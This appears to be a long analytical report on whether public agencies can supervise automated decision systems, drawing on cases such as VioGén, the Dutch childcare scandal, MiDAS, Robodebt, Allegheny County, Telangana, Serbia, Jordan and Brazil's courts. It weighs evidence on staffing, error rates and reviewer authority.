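In July 2024, Adam Satariano and Roser Toll Pifarré wrote in *The New York Times* about Lobna Hemid, whom VioGén rated as low risk after she reported her husband to the police. The police accepted the rating, and her husband killed her seven weeks later. The newspaper also described a judicial review of 98 killings of women whom the system had assessed, 55 of whom it had rated as negligible or low risk.

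Those deaths show that the check missed serious errors, but not how often it failed. Most women receive one of the two lowest ratings, so many killings would occur in that group even if the ratings were useful. If 85% of all assessed women had low or negligible ratings, compared with 56% of those killed, a woman in that group would have been less than a quarter as likely to be killed as one with a higher rating. The system would then be informative but still leave many women without the protection they needed.

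The 95% figure is also ambiguous. Officers can only raise a score, so the figure means they raised about 5%, and some of those changes may have been unnecessary. If far more than 5% of the women needed a higher level, the officers must have missed many of them. But no one knows how many needed one, partly because the police act on the scores. A woman who is not attacked again may never have been in danger, or police protection may have worked. Eticas had to rely on interviews and public data because the ministry did not give it access to the system.

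From 2013, the Dutch tax authority used a model to score the risk that an application for childcare benefit was wrong, and officials manually reviewed the applications with the highest scores. In *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), Amnesty International found that these officials were not told why the model had flagged an application. The model's risk factors included whether the applicant had Dutch nationality, so officials could be reviewing an application partly because of the applicant's nationality without knowing it.

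An official who isn't told why a family was flagged, like the benefits officer who sees only "high risk, 87%", has to look for anything that might be wrong. Many honest applications have some minor problem, such as a missing signature or a small fee that the parents paid late, and it can look like evidence of fraud to an official who knows the system flagged the family.

For years, the Dutch tax authority required parents to repay their whole childcare benefit if they could not prove that they had paid their full share of the costs, even if only a small amount was missing. Tens of thousands of parents received demands, often for tens of thousands of euros. Some lost their homes or their jobs. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Later that year, the Dutch data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for unlawful and discriminatory processing of nationality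 data, including in the risk model.

The evidence of unlawful processing is strong because the data protection authority had investigative powers and examined the tax authority's own systems. It is much less clear how much of the harm came from the model. Many families came under suspicion because they used a childminding agency that fraud teams were investigating, and the harsh repayment rule applied however an official had found the mistake. Telling reviewers why the model had flagged a case would probably have exposed the use of nationality sooner. But a careful reviewer who found a genuine error of €100 would still have had to apply a rule that could require the family to repay the full benefit.

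Spanish officers also had to worry about missed cases, while Dutch officials had to worry about false alarms. If the Spanish system failed to flag a woman in danger, she would receive little further attention. In the Netherlands, a person reviewed every family to which the model gave its highest scores. That should have made false alarms easier to correct, but a family's problems often began with that review.

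### When staff left the process

Michigan went further and used software to accuse people of fraud without anyone reviewing the case. The state's unemployment insurance agency introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in October 2013. The software compared claimants' reports with employers' data to find discrepancies. Some false alarms occurred because it could spread a person's earnings evenly over a quarter, including weeks when the person had not worked.

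MiDAS then sent claimants a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If they did not reply within about ten days, the system could find them guilty of fraud by default. The state demanded the money back with a penalty of up to four times the amount, plus interest, and could take the total from wages and tax refunds. No official had to check whether the claimant had received the questionnaire, or whether an employer had recorded the dates differently.

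Under pressure from a federal lawsuit, the agency later reviewed its fraud findings. Robert Charette summarised the results in *IEEE Spectrum* in 2018:

| How the agency made the finding | Fraud findings | Share that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| By the software alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| With some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% |

An earlier review of 22,427 fraud findings that the software made alone had put the error rate at 93%. The agency had no obvious reason to exaggerate its own mistakes, which makes the figures more credible. A person wrongly found to have committed fraud may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

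Cases with some human involvement had half the error rate of those without, but the rate was still extremely high. Both findings are uncertain evidence of how well human review worked. The agency did not assign cases to people at random, so the ones that staff handled may have been easier or harder to judge. "Some human involvement" could also mean anything from a full investigation to a few clicks.

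The error rate among fraud findings is also different from the share of errors that staff missed. Suppose staff review 100 flagged cases, of which 85 are false alarms, the same rate as in the group decided by software alone. If they confirm all 15 genuine cases and 44% of their findings are wrong, they must also have confirmed about 12 false alarms and dismissed the other 73. They would have caught 86% of the errors, even though nearly half of the people they accused were innocent. The real groups may have been too different for this calculation to apply, but it shows why we can't judge the reviewers from the two error rates without knowing how many cases they dismissed.

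The Michigan case also shows how hard it is for human review to make up for a very inaccurate system. A reviewer who catches six in seven wrong flags would be effective if 4% of the flags were wrong, but when 85% are wrong, the errors they miss make up a large share of the cases that remain. Better reviewers would have helped people in Michigan, but the agency needed to stop the system from producing so many false accusations.

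In 2015 the agency stopped using software alone to make fraud findings. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court allowed claimants to seek damages from the state for violations of their constitutional rights, and the state agreed to a $20 million settlement later that year. By then many claimants had spent years trying to clear debts they did not owe.

Australia removed staff from a different part of the process. Its welfare department had long compared the income people on benefits declared with their tax records. When the two differed, an officer investigated and, if necessary, asked the employer for payroll details. Under the scheme later known as Robodebt, which expanded nationally in 2016, the department instead asked the person to explain the difference. If they did not supply enough evidence, it averaged their yearly income across the periods when they received benefits.

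Averaging gives the wrong answer whenever income is uneven. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and was unemployed in the second half would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including the fortnights on benefits. The calculation would produce a debt even if the person had declared every dollar correctly. An officer with the payslips could see the error at once, but the scheme saved money because officers no longer had to collect payslips.

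The department went from pursuing about 20,000 discrepancies a year to pursuing as many as 20,000 a week. People had to find payslips that could be several years old, sometimes from employers that no longer existed. Those who could not were likely to owe money. The department had in effect transferred the checking to the public, who lacked the staff's access to employers and could not see the full calculation.

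When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.7 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million of it. A royal commission, a type of public inquiry, reported in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal". This is the strongest evidence in any of the seven cases because the inquiry could compel the release of documents, including internal legal advice, and require ministers and officials to testify under oath.

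But the findings do not suggest that adding an officer at the end of the process would have been enough. An average of someone's income could not by itself prove that they owed money, so an officer who only confirmed the arithmetic would have approved an unlawful debt. The missing check was the earlier investigation to obtain the facts the software lacked.

### Why hotline workers in Allegheny County resisted wrong scores

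Workers at the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide whether to send an investigator to a family. Since August 2016, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool has given them a score from 1 to 20, based on county records, that estimates how likely the authorities are to remove a child from the home within two years. For some of the highest scores, investigation is the default, and a worker needs a supervisor's approval to decide against it.

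For a time, a software fault made the tool miscalculate some of its inputs, so the scores workers saw were sometimes too high or too low. Neither the workers nor their managers knew. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova used the fault to study how workers responded to wrong scores. They recalculated the intended scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and decided.

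The workers used the tool, and their decisions changed after the county introduced it, but they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. They often investigated when the displayed score understated the risk and often declined to when it overstated the risk, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval. In Poland, by contrast, counsellors only had to type a reason to override the tool, but they almost never did.

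The difference probably comes from what the workers knew before they looked at the score. They had spoken to the person reporting the concern and could ask what had happened, who was in the home and whether the child was safe that night. The tool used administrative records but not the caller's account. Workers could also look up much of the family's history in the same county systems. When the software miscounted a family's previous contact with the authorities, a worker could find the real record and notice that the score looked odd.

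Their role also helped, because screening calls was already a skilled job before the county introduced the tool. The county presented the score as an addition to that job, so workers still had to form a view of the family. Polish counsellors had done similar work before 2014, but profiling turned their interviews into a way of filling in the tool's questionnaire, with about 20 seconds for each answer. In Allegheny County, workers could also share responsibility with the supervisor who gave approval, whereas Polish counsellors feared that a supervisor would blame them later.

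The study is limited by its definition of a "wrong" score, which was one that differed from what the tool should have calculated. Even a correctly calculated score might have been a poor assessment of the family. Many of the faults also changed the score only slightly. The study covers one county, which had invested heavily in its data systems. Its workers were correcting occasional faults in a tool that mostly worked, so the study doesn't show that they could have coped with a system as inaccurate as MiDAS.

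Later research suggests that the workers corrected for racial disparity in the tool's recommendations as well as for software faults. Hao-Fei Cheng, Logan Stapleton and colleagues found in 2022 that if the county had followed the tool alone, the share of Black children referred for investigation would have been 20 percentage points higher than the share of white children. With the workers' decisions, the gap was 9 points. In interviews, the workers said they considered the whole situation and tried to compensate for what they saw as the tool's weaknesses. The smaller gap does not prove that each decision was better for the child, and the workers disagreed with the tool often enough that some of their overrides were probably mistakes.

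## Do public agencies have the staff, skills and authority to supervise AI?

Allegheny County's hotline workers could catch wrong scores because they had spoken to the caller and could open the family's records. Most evidence on whether staff at other agencies could do the same is indirect. Auditors and parliamentary committees count vacancies, ask agencies to describe their practices, and check whether agencies have published the documents the law requires.

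Those figures suggest that the US and British governments are short of specialists, but they are much weaker evidence of how well staff review AI outputs. The invented benefits agency would need 27 reviewers to check every case properly, but if its budget provided for five and it employed five, it would have no vacancies. Another agency might lack data scientists but have plenty of officers who know the benefit rules. Measuring the quality of review directly means rechecking a sample of decisions to see what the reviewers missed, as US laboratories do with cell samples. This takes far more work than counting posts and is done less often.

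### The Agriculture Department

Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable". Rojas told a conference in Washington on 21 October 2026 that, after cuts, the department lacked the resources and contract support for it, Will reported. Rojas wants AI agents, systems that carry out tasks in several steps, to do the work "and then report back to us".

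Rojas would let agents run without a person only if each agent had a minimal role and minimal permissions. The agency would also need a good framework for managing risk, an analysis of its networks, and a "demilitarized zone", a buffer network that separates internal systems from the internet. It would have to monitor its networks and tools continuously and follow zero-trust principles, which require it to verify every request, including those from inside the network.

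These are mainly security controls that limit the damage if an agent malfunctions or an attacker takes it over. Some need little staff time once they are running. But they would not catch the early-payroll error. An agent that could only read wage records and draft recommendations would be acting within its permissions when it recommended stopping the claimant's payment. An officer would have to act on that draft, and would need as much time and knowledge as any other reviewer. Someone would also have to read the agents' reports.

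At the same event, Ajay Phogat, a senior adviser to the chief information officer at US Customs and Border Protection, argued for keeping humans in the loop. He said the security threat from AI is real and compared using the technology to giving a child a gun, where the person who hands it over is still responsible for what happens. This is not evidence that the customs agency has enough reviewers. Rojas and Phogat could both be right, because an agency remains responsible for its decisions even if it cannot check them.

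Rojas's "untenable" remark is weak evidence about a whole department. Rojas is one official, who works in IT security and was talking about resources in general. The remark does not show how many people check the department's decisions on food aid or farm loans, or how long they spend on each one.

### Three of ten posts at the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office leads the department's work on AI, and its Responsible AI Division is meant to help make AI systems safe and trustworthy. The division had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, according to *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026).

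Officials put the number of AI uses across the department at 378, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. That is 126 for each of the three people in the division, and would be about 38 each if all ten posts were filled. The officials thought the true number was probably higher, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026).

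The division, however, supports the military services and defence agencies, which carry out most of the responsible-AI work themselves, and is not supposed to check each system's outputs. The number of vacancies therefore does not show how many people check the results of, for example, a target-recognition system. Filling the posts would also not necessarily add seven people to oversight, because officials described the division's task as speeding up the adoption of AI by building trust in it.

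The Pentagon's central support for its components seems weak. In April 2026, four years after the Pentagon adopted its responsible-AI plan, 29 of the plan's 64 lines of work were unfinished. The council where components share responsible-AI problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials blamed competing priorities, including work on a toolkit for generative AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026), four components told GAO that collaboration would have helped with problems they had during the gap. The council still had no charter saying how often it should meet, and GAO warned that it could stop meeting again.

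GAO also surveyed ten components in the summer of 2025 and asked each about one AI system. EconoTimes gives these results:

- Nine had set up an oversight body in their guidance or begun to.
- Seven said they would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and three did not know whether anyone would.
- Six had identified operational risks, and four had not.
- Four said that none of the system's requirements matched the department's principles for responsible AI.

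The answers about monitoring come closest to evidence on supervision itself. But seven components reported only that they intended to monitor, which does not show that anyone will have the time or notice a mistake. The other three may not have known what they would do because their systems were still in development. GAO cautioned that ten systems cannot represent the whole department.

Some components also lacked tools or information. The Marine Corps reported that responsible-AI tools were not available on its classified networks, and the Air Force reported that it could not learn enough about the data or algorithms in suppliers' proprietary models. More staff would not solve either problem without access to these tools and this information.

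GAO recommended that the department give the council a charter and address the division's staffing needs. The department agreed to both, but GAO had set no completion date and still listed the recommendations as open in late October. Officials in the AI office had told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the vacancies or add staff during a restructuring. Since August 2025 the office has reported to an under secretary instead of directly to the deputy secretary. Under a strategy issued in January 2026, the department is to become an "AI first" fighting force, so demand for the division's help will probably grow.

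The department may not know how many of its people have the relevant skills. In an earlier report, GAO recommended that the department assign responsibility for finishing the work of defining and identifying its AI workforce. The department partially agreed. In its October report, GAO suggested that Congress consider ordering the department to carry out GAO's earlier recommendations on AI.

A vacancy rate can also fall without any hiring if an agency cuts its authorised posts. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's independent weapons-testing office to cut its authorised civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. With all 30 posts filled, the office would have had no vacancies despite losing about three-quarters of its positions. Staffing later partly recovered. Likewise,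 the Responsible AI Division would have no vacancies if it cut its authorised posts from ten to three.

### Skills and old computer systems in Britain

British evidence covers more of government, but in less detail for any one office. In March 2024 the National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending for Parliament, published a survey of government bodies. AI was not yet widely used, but 70% of the bodies were piloting or planning it, according to the NAO's *Government encouraged to tackle barriers to realising the benefits of AI*.

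A year later, the Committee of Public Accounts, a committee of MPs, cited the survey in *Use of AI in Government* (2025). Of the bodies that responded, 70% said that difficulty recruiting and keeping staff with AI skills was a barrier to adopting AI. About half the roles advertised in the civil service's digital and data recruitment campaigns in 2024 went unfilled. The government had acknowledged that its pay was uncompetitive with the private sector, and the MPs doubted that its planned reforms would succeed where earlier ones had failed.

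The recruitment figure covers only the roles advertised in those campaigns, so it does not mean that half of the government's digital jobs were empty. The British public sector employs nearly 100,000 digital and data professionals, according to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026), but that total does not show how many of them supervise AI. Someone who maintains a tax website counts as a digital professional but may never see the output of a fraud model.

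Data scientists would mostly help an agency find errors that recur across many claims, rather than judge individual claims. The British figures are therefore better evidence that agencies will struggle to find such errors than that their caseworkers are unqualified.

Agencies also need specialists when they are buying a system. The National Audit Office's *Good practice guide for organisations using AI* (2026) describes an imbalance of knowledge between large technology suppliers and the officials who buy from them, and says that leaders without specialist knowledge usually decide on funding, scope and procurement. In the United States, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) found that some federal officials reported difficulty getting data scientists and other AI experts to evaluate contractors' proposals. An agency that buys a system without expert advice may not ask what its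 reviewers will see on the screen.

Old computer systems can limit reviewers too. The Committee of Public Accounts reported that 21 of the government's 72 highest-risk legacy (outdated) systems still had no funding for repair or replacement. The MPs were mainly worried that poor data in old systems would hold back the adoption of AI, but reviewers often need the same records as the AI. If a benefits officer has to open a separate, slow system to find the date of a wage payment, a check that should take five minutes might take ten. If the record is wrong, the officer may rely on it too and confirm the AI's mistake.

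Newer British reports suggest that these problems persist. The NAO's 2026 guide again referred to persistent shortages of specialist skills. The House of Commons committee still called poor data, lack of skills and old IT "fundamental barriers" in a letter that asked the Cabinet Office to reply by 23 March 2026. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee reported in June that outdated and insecure systems were common across the public sector. None of these documents repeats the 2024 survey, so they cannot show whether the shortage has grown or shrunk since.

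### Can the time AI saves pay for reviewers?

An agency short of reviewers might hope to cover reviews with the time AI saves on other work. At the Washington conference, a State Department official estimated that the department's chatbot saves people an average of about two hours a week. Across 1,000 employees, that would be about 2,000 hours a week, equivalent to 50 people working 40 hours each.

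The National Audit Office explains that such savings rarely turn into available staff because saving a few minutes on many tasks seldom frees a useful block of time. Faster individual steps also do not speed up a whole process that still has to wait for approvals or human judgement. In the example, 1,000 people would each have two extra hours scattered across the week, so the department would not have 50 people it could move to reviewing decisions. It could give each person one or two hours of review a week, but only if they were qualified and managers had not already counted the time as a budget saving.

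Like Bainbridge, the NAO expects automation to leave staff with the harder cases and the job of overseeing the technology. It advises audit committees to watch for overreliance on automated systems and for external uses of AI that unexpectedly increase an organisation's workload, as AI-assisted drafting may have done at the Japan Patent Office. The NAO bases these warnings on its wider work, and the guide does not measure how often the problems occur.

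In its July 2026 report *Effective government workforce planning is key*, the National Audit Office told departments to plan for how AI will affect staffing levels, roles and skills. Departments are also under pressure to cut staff costs, which total £260 billion across the public sector. If they cut caseworkers as soon as an AI system arrives, they could lose the people who know enough to check it. Experienced caseworkers would be especially hard to replace, since a new recruit may need years of ordinary casework to recognise an unusual claim.

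### What happened to earlier US mandates

The US government had trouble carrying out its rules on AI well before the recent cuts. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) examined two executive orders and a law, adopted between 2019 and 2020, that required federal agencies to plan for AI, disclose how they used it and build expertise. They divided the three texts into 45 requirements and searched public records in October and November 2022 for evidence that agencies had met them.

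Fewer than 40% of the 45 requirements could be publicly verified as implemented. About 88% of the agencies that probably had to publish a plan for their regulatory work on AI had not done so. Roughly half or more had not published an inventory of their AI uses, including some agencies that demonstrably used machine learning.

Agencies may have met some of the requirements that the researchers could not verify. An agency might have trained its staff without announcing it, for example, and the researchers acknowledged that they could have missed such work. The results are stronger for plans and inventories because agencies were required to publish them, so a list of systems that was compiled but never published did not meet the requirement.

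Lawrence and colleagues attribute the failures to a lack of expertise, staff and committed leadership, made worse by vague instructions about which agencies and systems the rules covered. They cite an estimate that less than 2% of new PhD graduates in machine learning went into government in 2020, while 60% went into industry. But the study did not compare well-staffed agencies with poorly staffed ones, so it can't show how much of the failure was due to a shortage of people rather than unclear rules or low priority. An agency with enough staff may also ignore a paperwork requirement that nobody enforces.

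Bolton, Potter and Thrower studied 22,000 regulations that passed through the White House office that reviews them, and found that vacant leadership posts, too few staff and high workloads made it harder for the office to advance the president's priorities. The study concerned regulations, not AI, but it offers more direct evidence than a vacancy count because it linked staffing to what a reviewing office achieved.

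Congress later wrote the inventory requirement into law. GAO then found that agencies had still not met all federal AI requirements and made 35 recommendations, including that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issue the guidance the law required. OMB's 2025 memorandum has since set new requirements, so the 2022 figures don't show how many agencies comply today. Some gaps have persisted, though. In testimony to Congress about AI at the Department of Veterans Affairs, GAO listed 26 unimplemented recommendations on how the department manages its IT resources, and another to update its AI inventory.

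An agency cannot assign reviewers to a system it does not know it has, so an incomplete inventory is a basic problem for supervision. Britain's public records had a similar gap. By January 2025, government bodies had published only 33 records on the official website for tools that assist public-sector decisions. A department may know about a tool that is missing from the website, but outsiders cannot ask who checks a tool they don't know exists.

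### Who can stop a project, and who can reject an output?

Specialists may have considerable authority over an AI project while the people who use the system every day have very little. For *Oversight Structures for Agentic AI in Public-Sector Organizations*, Schmitz, Rystrøm and Batzner (2025) interviewed six German officials from three federal agencies, two state agencies and one municipal agency. The agencies had separate units for data protection, cybersecurity and accessibility, which could veto a project. These units usually became involved when a project began, used new kinds of data or reached a new stage. After the units approved a project, the officials generally did not treat oversight as a continuing task.

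That arrangement can stop a bad system before it is used, but it does little about errors that appear later. A data protection officer might approve the benefits model in March after checking that it may lawfully use wage records. The early-payroll errors would not appear until December, when only the benefits officers would be looking at the model's recommendations.

The officials said that digital skills were generally low outside specialist units and that workloads were often very high. Staff therefore saw extra duties, such as supervising imperfect digital tools, as a burden. Only one official reported that their organisation had a dedicated AI governance body with formal authority.

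Schmitz and colleagues conclude that agents need continuous supervision, and that much of it has to move to the departments that use them. An agent may take too many actions for staff to consult a separate compliance unit about each one. Staff in those departments understand the work, but the officials described them as overloaded and short of digital skills. The researchers recognise the need for more training, some central oversight, and controls that non-technical staff can understand. Staff would still not have time for this new responsibility unless managers also gave them less other work.

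Six interviews can identify problems but not show how common they are. The officials had all taken a course on AI in the public sector that Schmitz coordinated, so they probably knew more about AI than most of their colleagues. Only one was a municipal official, so the study cannot show whether towns and cities have less capacity than national agencies. A small council may have no separate AI or data science team, which could make it weaker at finding patterns, but its caseworkers might know their clients better, which could make it stronger at judging individual cases.

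The interviews were about how organisations oversee projects, and a unit's power to veto a project does not mean that a caseworker can safely reject a tool's recommendation. The clearest evidence on whether caseworkers can do so still comes from the Polish job centres, where counsellors had the formal power to override the tool but feared repercussions if they did. Staffing figures do not measure that kind of pressure. The NAO's guide lists human oversight among the possible safeguards, but none of its suggested questions for audit committees concerns how many cases each reviewer handles or whether staff can reject an output without being penalised.

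## What changes where the state itself has few staff and poor records?

The benefits officer could catch the early-payroll error because the wage records were right and only the recommendation was wrong. Many governments have worse records. If the file contains another person's wages, someone has to visit the claimant or call the employer to find the error. If each recommendation required a two-hour visit, the invented agency would need 160 reviewers instead of 27.

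### Copied forms and early burdens

Two ideas from development research help explain what can happen when a government with few staff adopts a rule designed for one with many. In *Looking Like a State*, Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2012) asked how governments can spend decades reforming their administrations without improving them.

Their first answer is "isomorphic mimicry", adopting the outward form of an institution that works elsewhere without its function. A police force can have the same organisation chart and manual as a Danish one and still fail to keep order. Mimicry lasts because organisations are rewarded for it and can justify themselves more easily by pointing to a "best practice" from abroad than by showing results. Donors often encourage this by counting reforms adopted and training sessions held.

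Their second answer is "premature load bearing", which means giving a weak organisation complex or burdensome tasks before it can carry them out. *Capability Traps* (2010), by the same researchers, warns that such demands can cause an organisation's existing capability to weaken or even collapse.

Neither paper is about AI, so applying these ideas to human-in-the-loop requirements is an inference. A ministry can copy the wording of Article 14 of the EU AI Act in a week, but it may need years to recruit people who can do what the article describes. Until then, its review may exist only in name, which would be mimicry. Premature load bearing can occur even if everyone takes the rule seriously. If an office with five caseworkers must review every output, it has less time for home visits and complaints, which may have been its best ways of finding mistakes.

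Pritchett and colleagues also say that governments usually respond to a failed policy by writing a better one, training the staff, protecting one project with its own resources, or spending more. Reformers rarely scale the policy down to what the organisation can do, because that is "professionally and normatively unattractive". With AI, scaling down would mean using the system for fewer decisions.

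The theory allows for some borrowing, because some solutions, such as vaccines, work almost everywhere. Its main concern is services that depend on staff discretion and face-to-face contact. Software that automatically logs each use of AI is closer to a vaccine, while judging whether a family is poor depends much more on local knowledge. ODI, a British think tank, objects to the theory, pointing out that mimicry in biology benefits the mimic. A copied rule might also help before an agency can fully apply it, for example by giving claimants something to rely on in court.

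### Telangana's cancelled ration cards

In the Indian state of Telangana, people had to go to court over ration cards, which entitle poor families to subsidised food. The state uses a system called Samagra Vedika, run by the company Posidex Technologies, to build profiles of residents from government records. Officials can then look for card holders who seem too well off, for instance because they appear to own a vehicle.

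The difficult step is deciding which records belong to the same person. Without a reliable identity number in every database, software has to compare details such as names and addresses. It can mistake a card holder for a nearby car owner with the same name. The Reporters' Collective, an Indian group of investigative journalists, described a poor woman the system treated as rich and a living man it treated as dead. The government stopped their food and pension.

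Even a small share of false matches affects many people. In 2025 the state expected to have about 9.56 million households with ration cards, according to South First. If the system wrongly matched 1% of them, more than 95,000 households could lose their rations.

A field check is well suited to this kind of error because an official who visits the home can see whether there is a car outside and whether the man is alive, without knowing anything about the software. India's Ministry of Consumer Affairs, Food & Public Distribution told parliament that it had advised states to verify cards properly, including in the field. But according to The Hindu's *Supreme Court slams Telangana for ‘en masse’ cancellation*, the court heard in 2022 that Telangana had cancelled about 1.9 million cards without giving notice, holding hearings or surveying the families' living conditions.

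Deccan Herald put the total number of cancelled cards at 2.1 million and reported that officials had applied 17 criteria. The cancellations followed a 2016 central government directive, so some of the cards may have been duplicates. The total does not measure how many families the software matched wrongly.

The state's High Court had dismissed a petition against the cancellations, but in April 2022 the Supreme Court of India (2022) ordered Telangana to check all the cancelled cards in the field. If an official can visit ten households a day, 1.9 million visits take 190,000 working days, or a year's work for 760 people. Checking just the 163,000 cards that The Siasat Daily reported as cancelled in Hyderabad would take about 65 people a year. The state had avoided this work earlier by using software to cancel the cards without checking them in the field.

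A visit made years later is also a worse check, because the family may have moved, lost its documents or started earning more since the cancellation. The share of cards that officials restore could therefore easily be lower than the share they wrongly cancelled.

Individual cases moved slowly. At least five women went to the High Court, which said in November 2023, 19 months after the Supreme Court's order, that two of the petitioners were eligible for food. According to The Reporters' Collective, the women still had to wait for the state to issue new cards. A few cases brought by people who found a lawyer cannot establish an error rate for 1.9 million cards, but they show how long a family could go without food before anyone corrected a mistake.

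The state went on to use the same software to screen applications for new cards, according to South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024). Deccan Chronicle reported that the later process included human review, with local scrutiny and detailed field surveys before senior officials gave final approval. At the time of that report, Hanamkonda district had received 32,987 applications and issued 323 cards, with the rest still under review. When an office has few staff, careful checks before a decision also make hungry people wait.

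### What caseworkers could change in Serbia and Jordan

Serbia's social card register, in use since March 2022, has relied on human review from the start. It combines about 135 sets of personal data on recipients of social benefits and their relatives. The register selects cases, flags discrepancies and suggests possible solutions, and social workers are then supposed to investigate. The Council of Europe calls the system "fairly rudimentary" and does not regard it as algorithmic decision-making, because social workers in theory have the final say. But it found that in practice they tend to defer to "the computer" instead of investigating, much as many Polish job counsellors did.

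The register did give social workers more information. They can now see property that a claimant owns anywhere in Serbia, not just in the claimant's places of birth and residence as before, according to a defence of the register quoted in the China-CEE Institute's *Weekly Briefing, Vol. 71. No. 1 (RS) March 2024* (2024). This helps them find a second home that a claimant did not declare, but the register does not show whether the home is a ruin or a cousin lives in it.

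Claimants have less information to use when they challenge a decision. Serbia's government has not published its algorithm, and Amnesty International's *Trapped by Automation* (2023) criticises the appeals process as unclear and complex. People who don't know which piece of data counted against them may send in the wrong evidence.

*Social Card continues to push poor people out*, by the Serbian rights group A 11 Initiative, reports that more than 60,000 people lost their right to financial assistance in the first four years of Serbia's Social Card law. The figure for the year to March 2026 was 2,756. The group bases its report on official data it requested, and it wants the government to abolish the system. The government has said the system is meant to distribute benefits more fairly and prevent fraud, according to ESCR-Net, a network of human rights groups. The China-CEE Institute also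 quotes the defence that the number of recipients was already falling slightly before the register began.

That defence is correct. The total doesn't show how many people had hidden property and how many the register got wrong, and some would have left the benefit anyway. But the government could estimate how many were removed wrongly by having social workers investigate a random sample of the cases from scratch.

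The World Bank funded the register as part of a loan of €82.6 million. Amnesty International contacted the Bank five times about it and had received no answer when it published its report. RFE/RL reported that the Bank has called such registries a "tool for inclusion". To be one, the register would have to find people who are entitled to help but do not receive it, and A 11 Initiative says it increasingly fails to do so.

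The World Bank also supported Jordan's Takaful programme, which began in 2019 and pays selected families roughly $56 to $192 a month. Its algorithm ranks applicants by 57 indicators, including household size and whether they own cars, livestock or businesses (Toh and Braunschweiger, 2023, *Jordan*). The data come from more than 30 government agencies.

A home visit would help less here than in Telangana. Suppose a family owns an old car that the parents need to get to work. A visiting official will find the car and confirm that the record is correct, even though the family is poor. To correct the result, the official would need authority to depart from the ranking, or someone would have to change how much a car counts. The Intercept (2023) reported that the National Aid Fund, which runs Takaful, declined to disclose its full list of indicators and their weights. A family that appeals might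 therefore be able to prove that it had sold its car without knowing whether that would change the result.

In *Automated Neglect* (2023), Human Rights Watch found that errors, discriminatory policies and stereotypes about poverty undermined Jordan's Takaful programme. In reply, the World Bank called Takaful "amongst the most redistributive and cost-effective poverty reduction programs" in Jordan, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The Bank agreed that technology cannot replace contact between institutions and people, and said it was working with the National Aid Fund to refine the algorithm.

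Some poor households were excluded because the programme was too small, not because of errors. Human Rights Watch (2023) reports that it was due to reach about 120,000 households in 2023, while the government had found around 580,000 below the poverty line the year before. Even a perfect ranking with perfect reviewers would have left out about 460,000 poor households. Human Rights Watch wants Jordan to replace this kind of targeting with universal social protection, which would make the ranking unnecessary but cost much more.

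### Brazil's judges and the 2025 resolution

Brazil's courts have good statistics and a large staff, but very few judges for their caseload. In March 2025 the National Justice Council (CNJ), which oversees the courts, adopted one of the more demanding rules on human supervision. *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) bans systems whose results people cannot review or change. Judges may use generative AI only as an aid. They must interpret, verify and review what it produces, and they remain fully responsible for the decision. The systems must let users examine the generated content and the data behind it in detail.

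The resolution therefore covers information and authority well, and it requires training. Like the European and North American texts, it does not specify how much time a judge needs.

| | Brazil | Europe |
|---|---|---|
| Judges per 100,000 people | 9 | 18 |
| New cases per judge | 2,103 | 249 |
| Pending cases per judge | 4,300 | 145 |
| Cases closed per judge | 2,389 | 252 |

These figures are for Brazil in 2024 and come from CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2025* (2025). Rising caseloads in Brazil have been widening the gap. Campos (2026) reports in *Data Venia* that new cases rose by 61% between 2009 and 2025, while the number of judges rose by 18%. New cases per judge therefore grew by more than a third.

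In 2023 the average Brazilian judge resolved 8.6 cases per working day, according to CNJ's *Justiça em Números 2024*. In an eight-hour day, that leaves 56 minutes per case for everything, including hearings. Brazil's courts handle huge numbers of tax-collection cases, many of which probably need only a few minutes of a judge's time, and they employ about 15 other staff for every judge. But checking an AI-drafted ruling against a long file may well take a judge more than an hour.

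Judges are also under pressure to clear old cases. State courts aimed in 2025 to decide every case pending since 2010 or earlier, and reached 33.91% of that target, according to CNJ (2026). A judge that far behind is especially tempted to accept a plausible AI draft.

Evidence on compliance comes from the council's survey of 51 courts in November 2025, eight months after it adopted the resolution. CNJ's *Inteligência Artificial no Poder Judiciário Nacional* (2025) reports that 33 courts were using AI, 26 had an AI committee, and 45% had no formal guidance on personal use of generative AI. The courts ranked a shortage of specialised staff among their most serious difficulties.

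When generative AI helps to write a ruling, the resolution lets the judge choose whether to mention it in the text, but the court's internal system must record it automatically. The log may therefore be the only sign that AI was involved. Of the 33 courts to which the question about logs applied, 16 had such a log, four were developing one and 13 had none. In the 17 courts without a log, nobody could easily identify the AI-assisted rulings to check how well judges had reviewed them.

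Some courts may find it hard to log AI use because their staff use personal accounts, whose activity a court can't readily record. Twelve of the 51 relied on personal accounts, half of them free ones. The resolution allows judges to subscribe privately, under certain conditions, if their court offers no suitable system.

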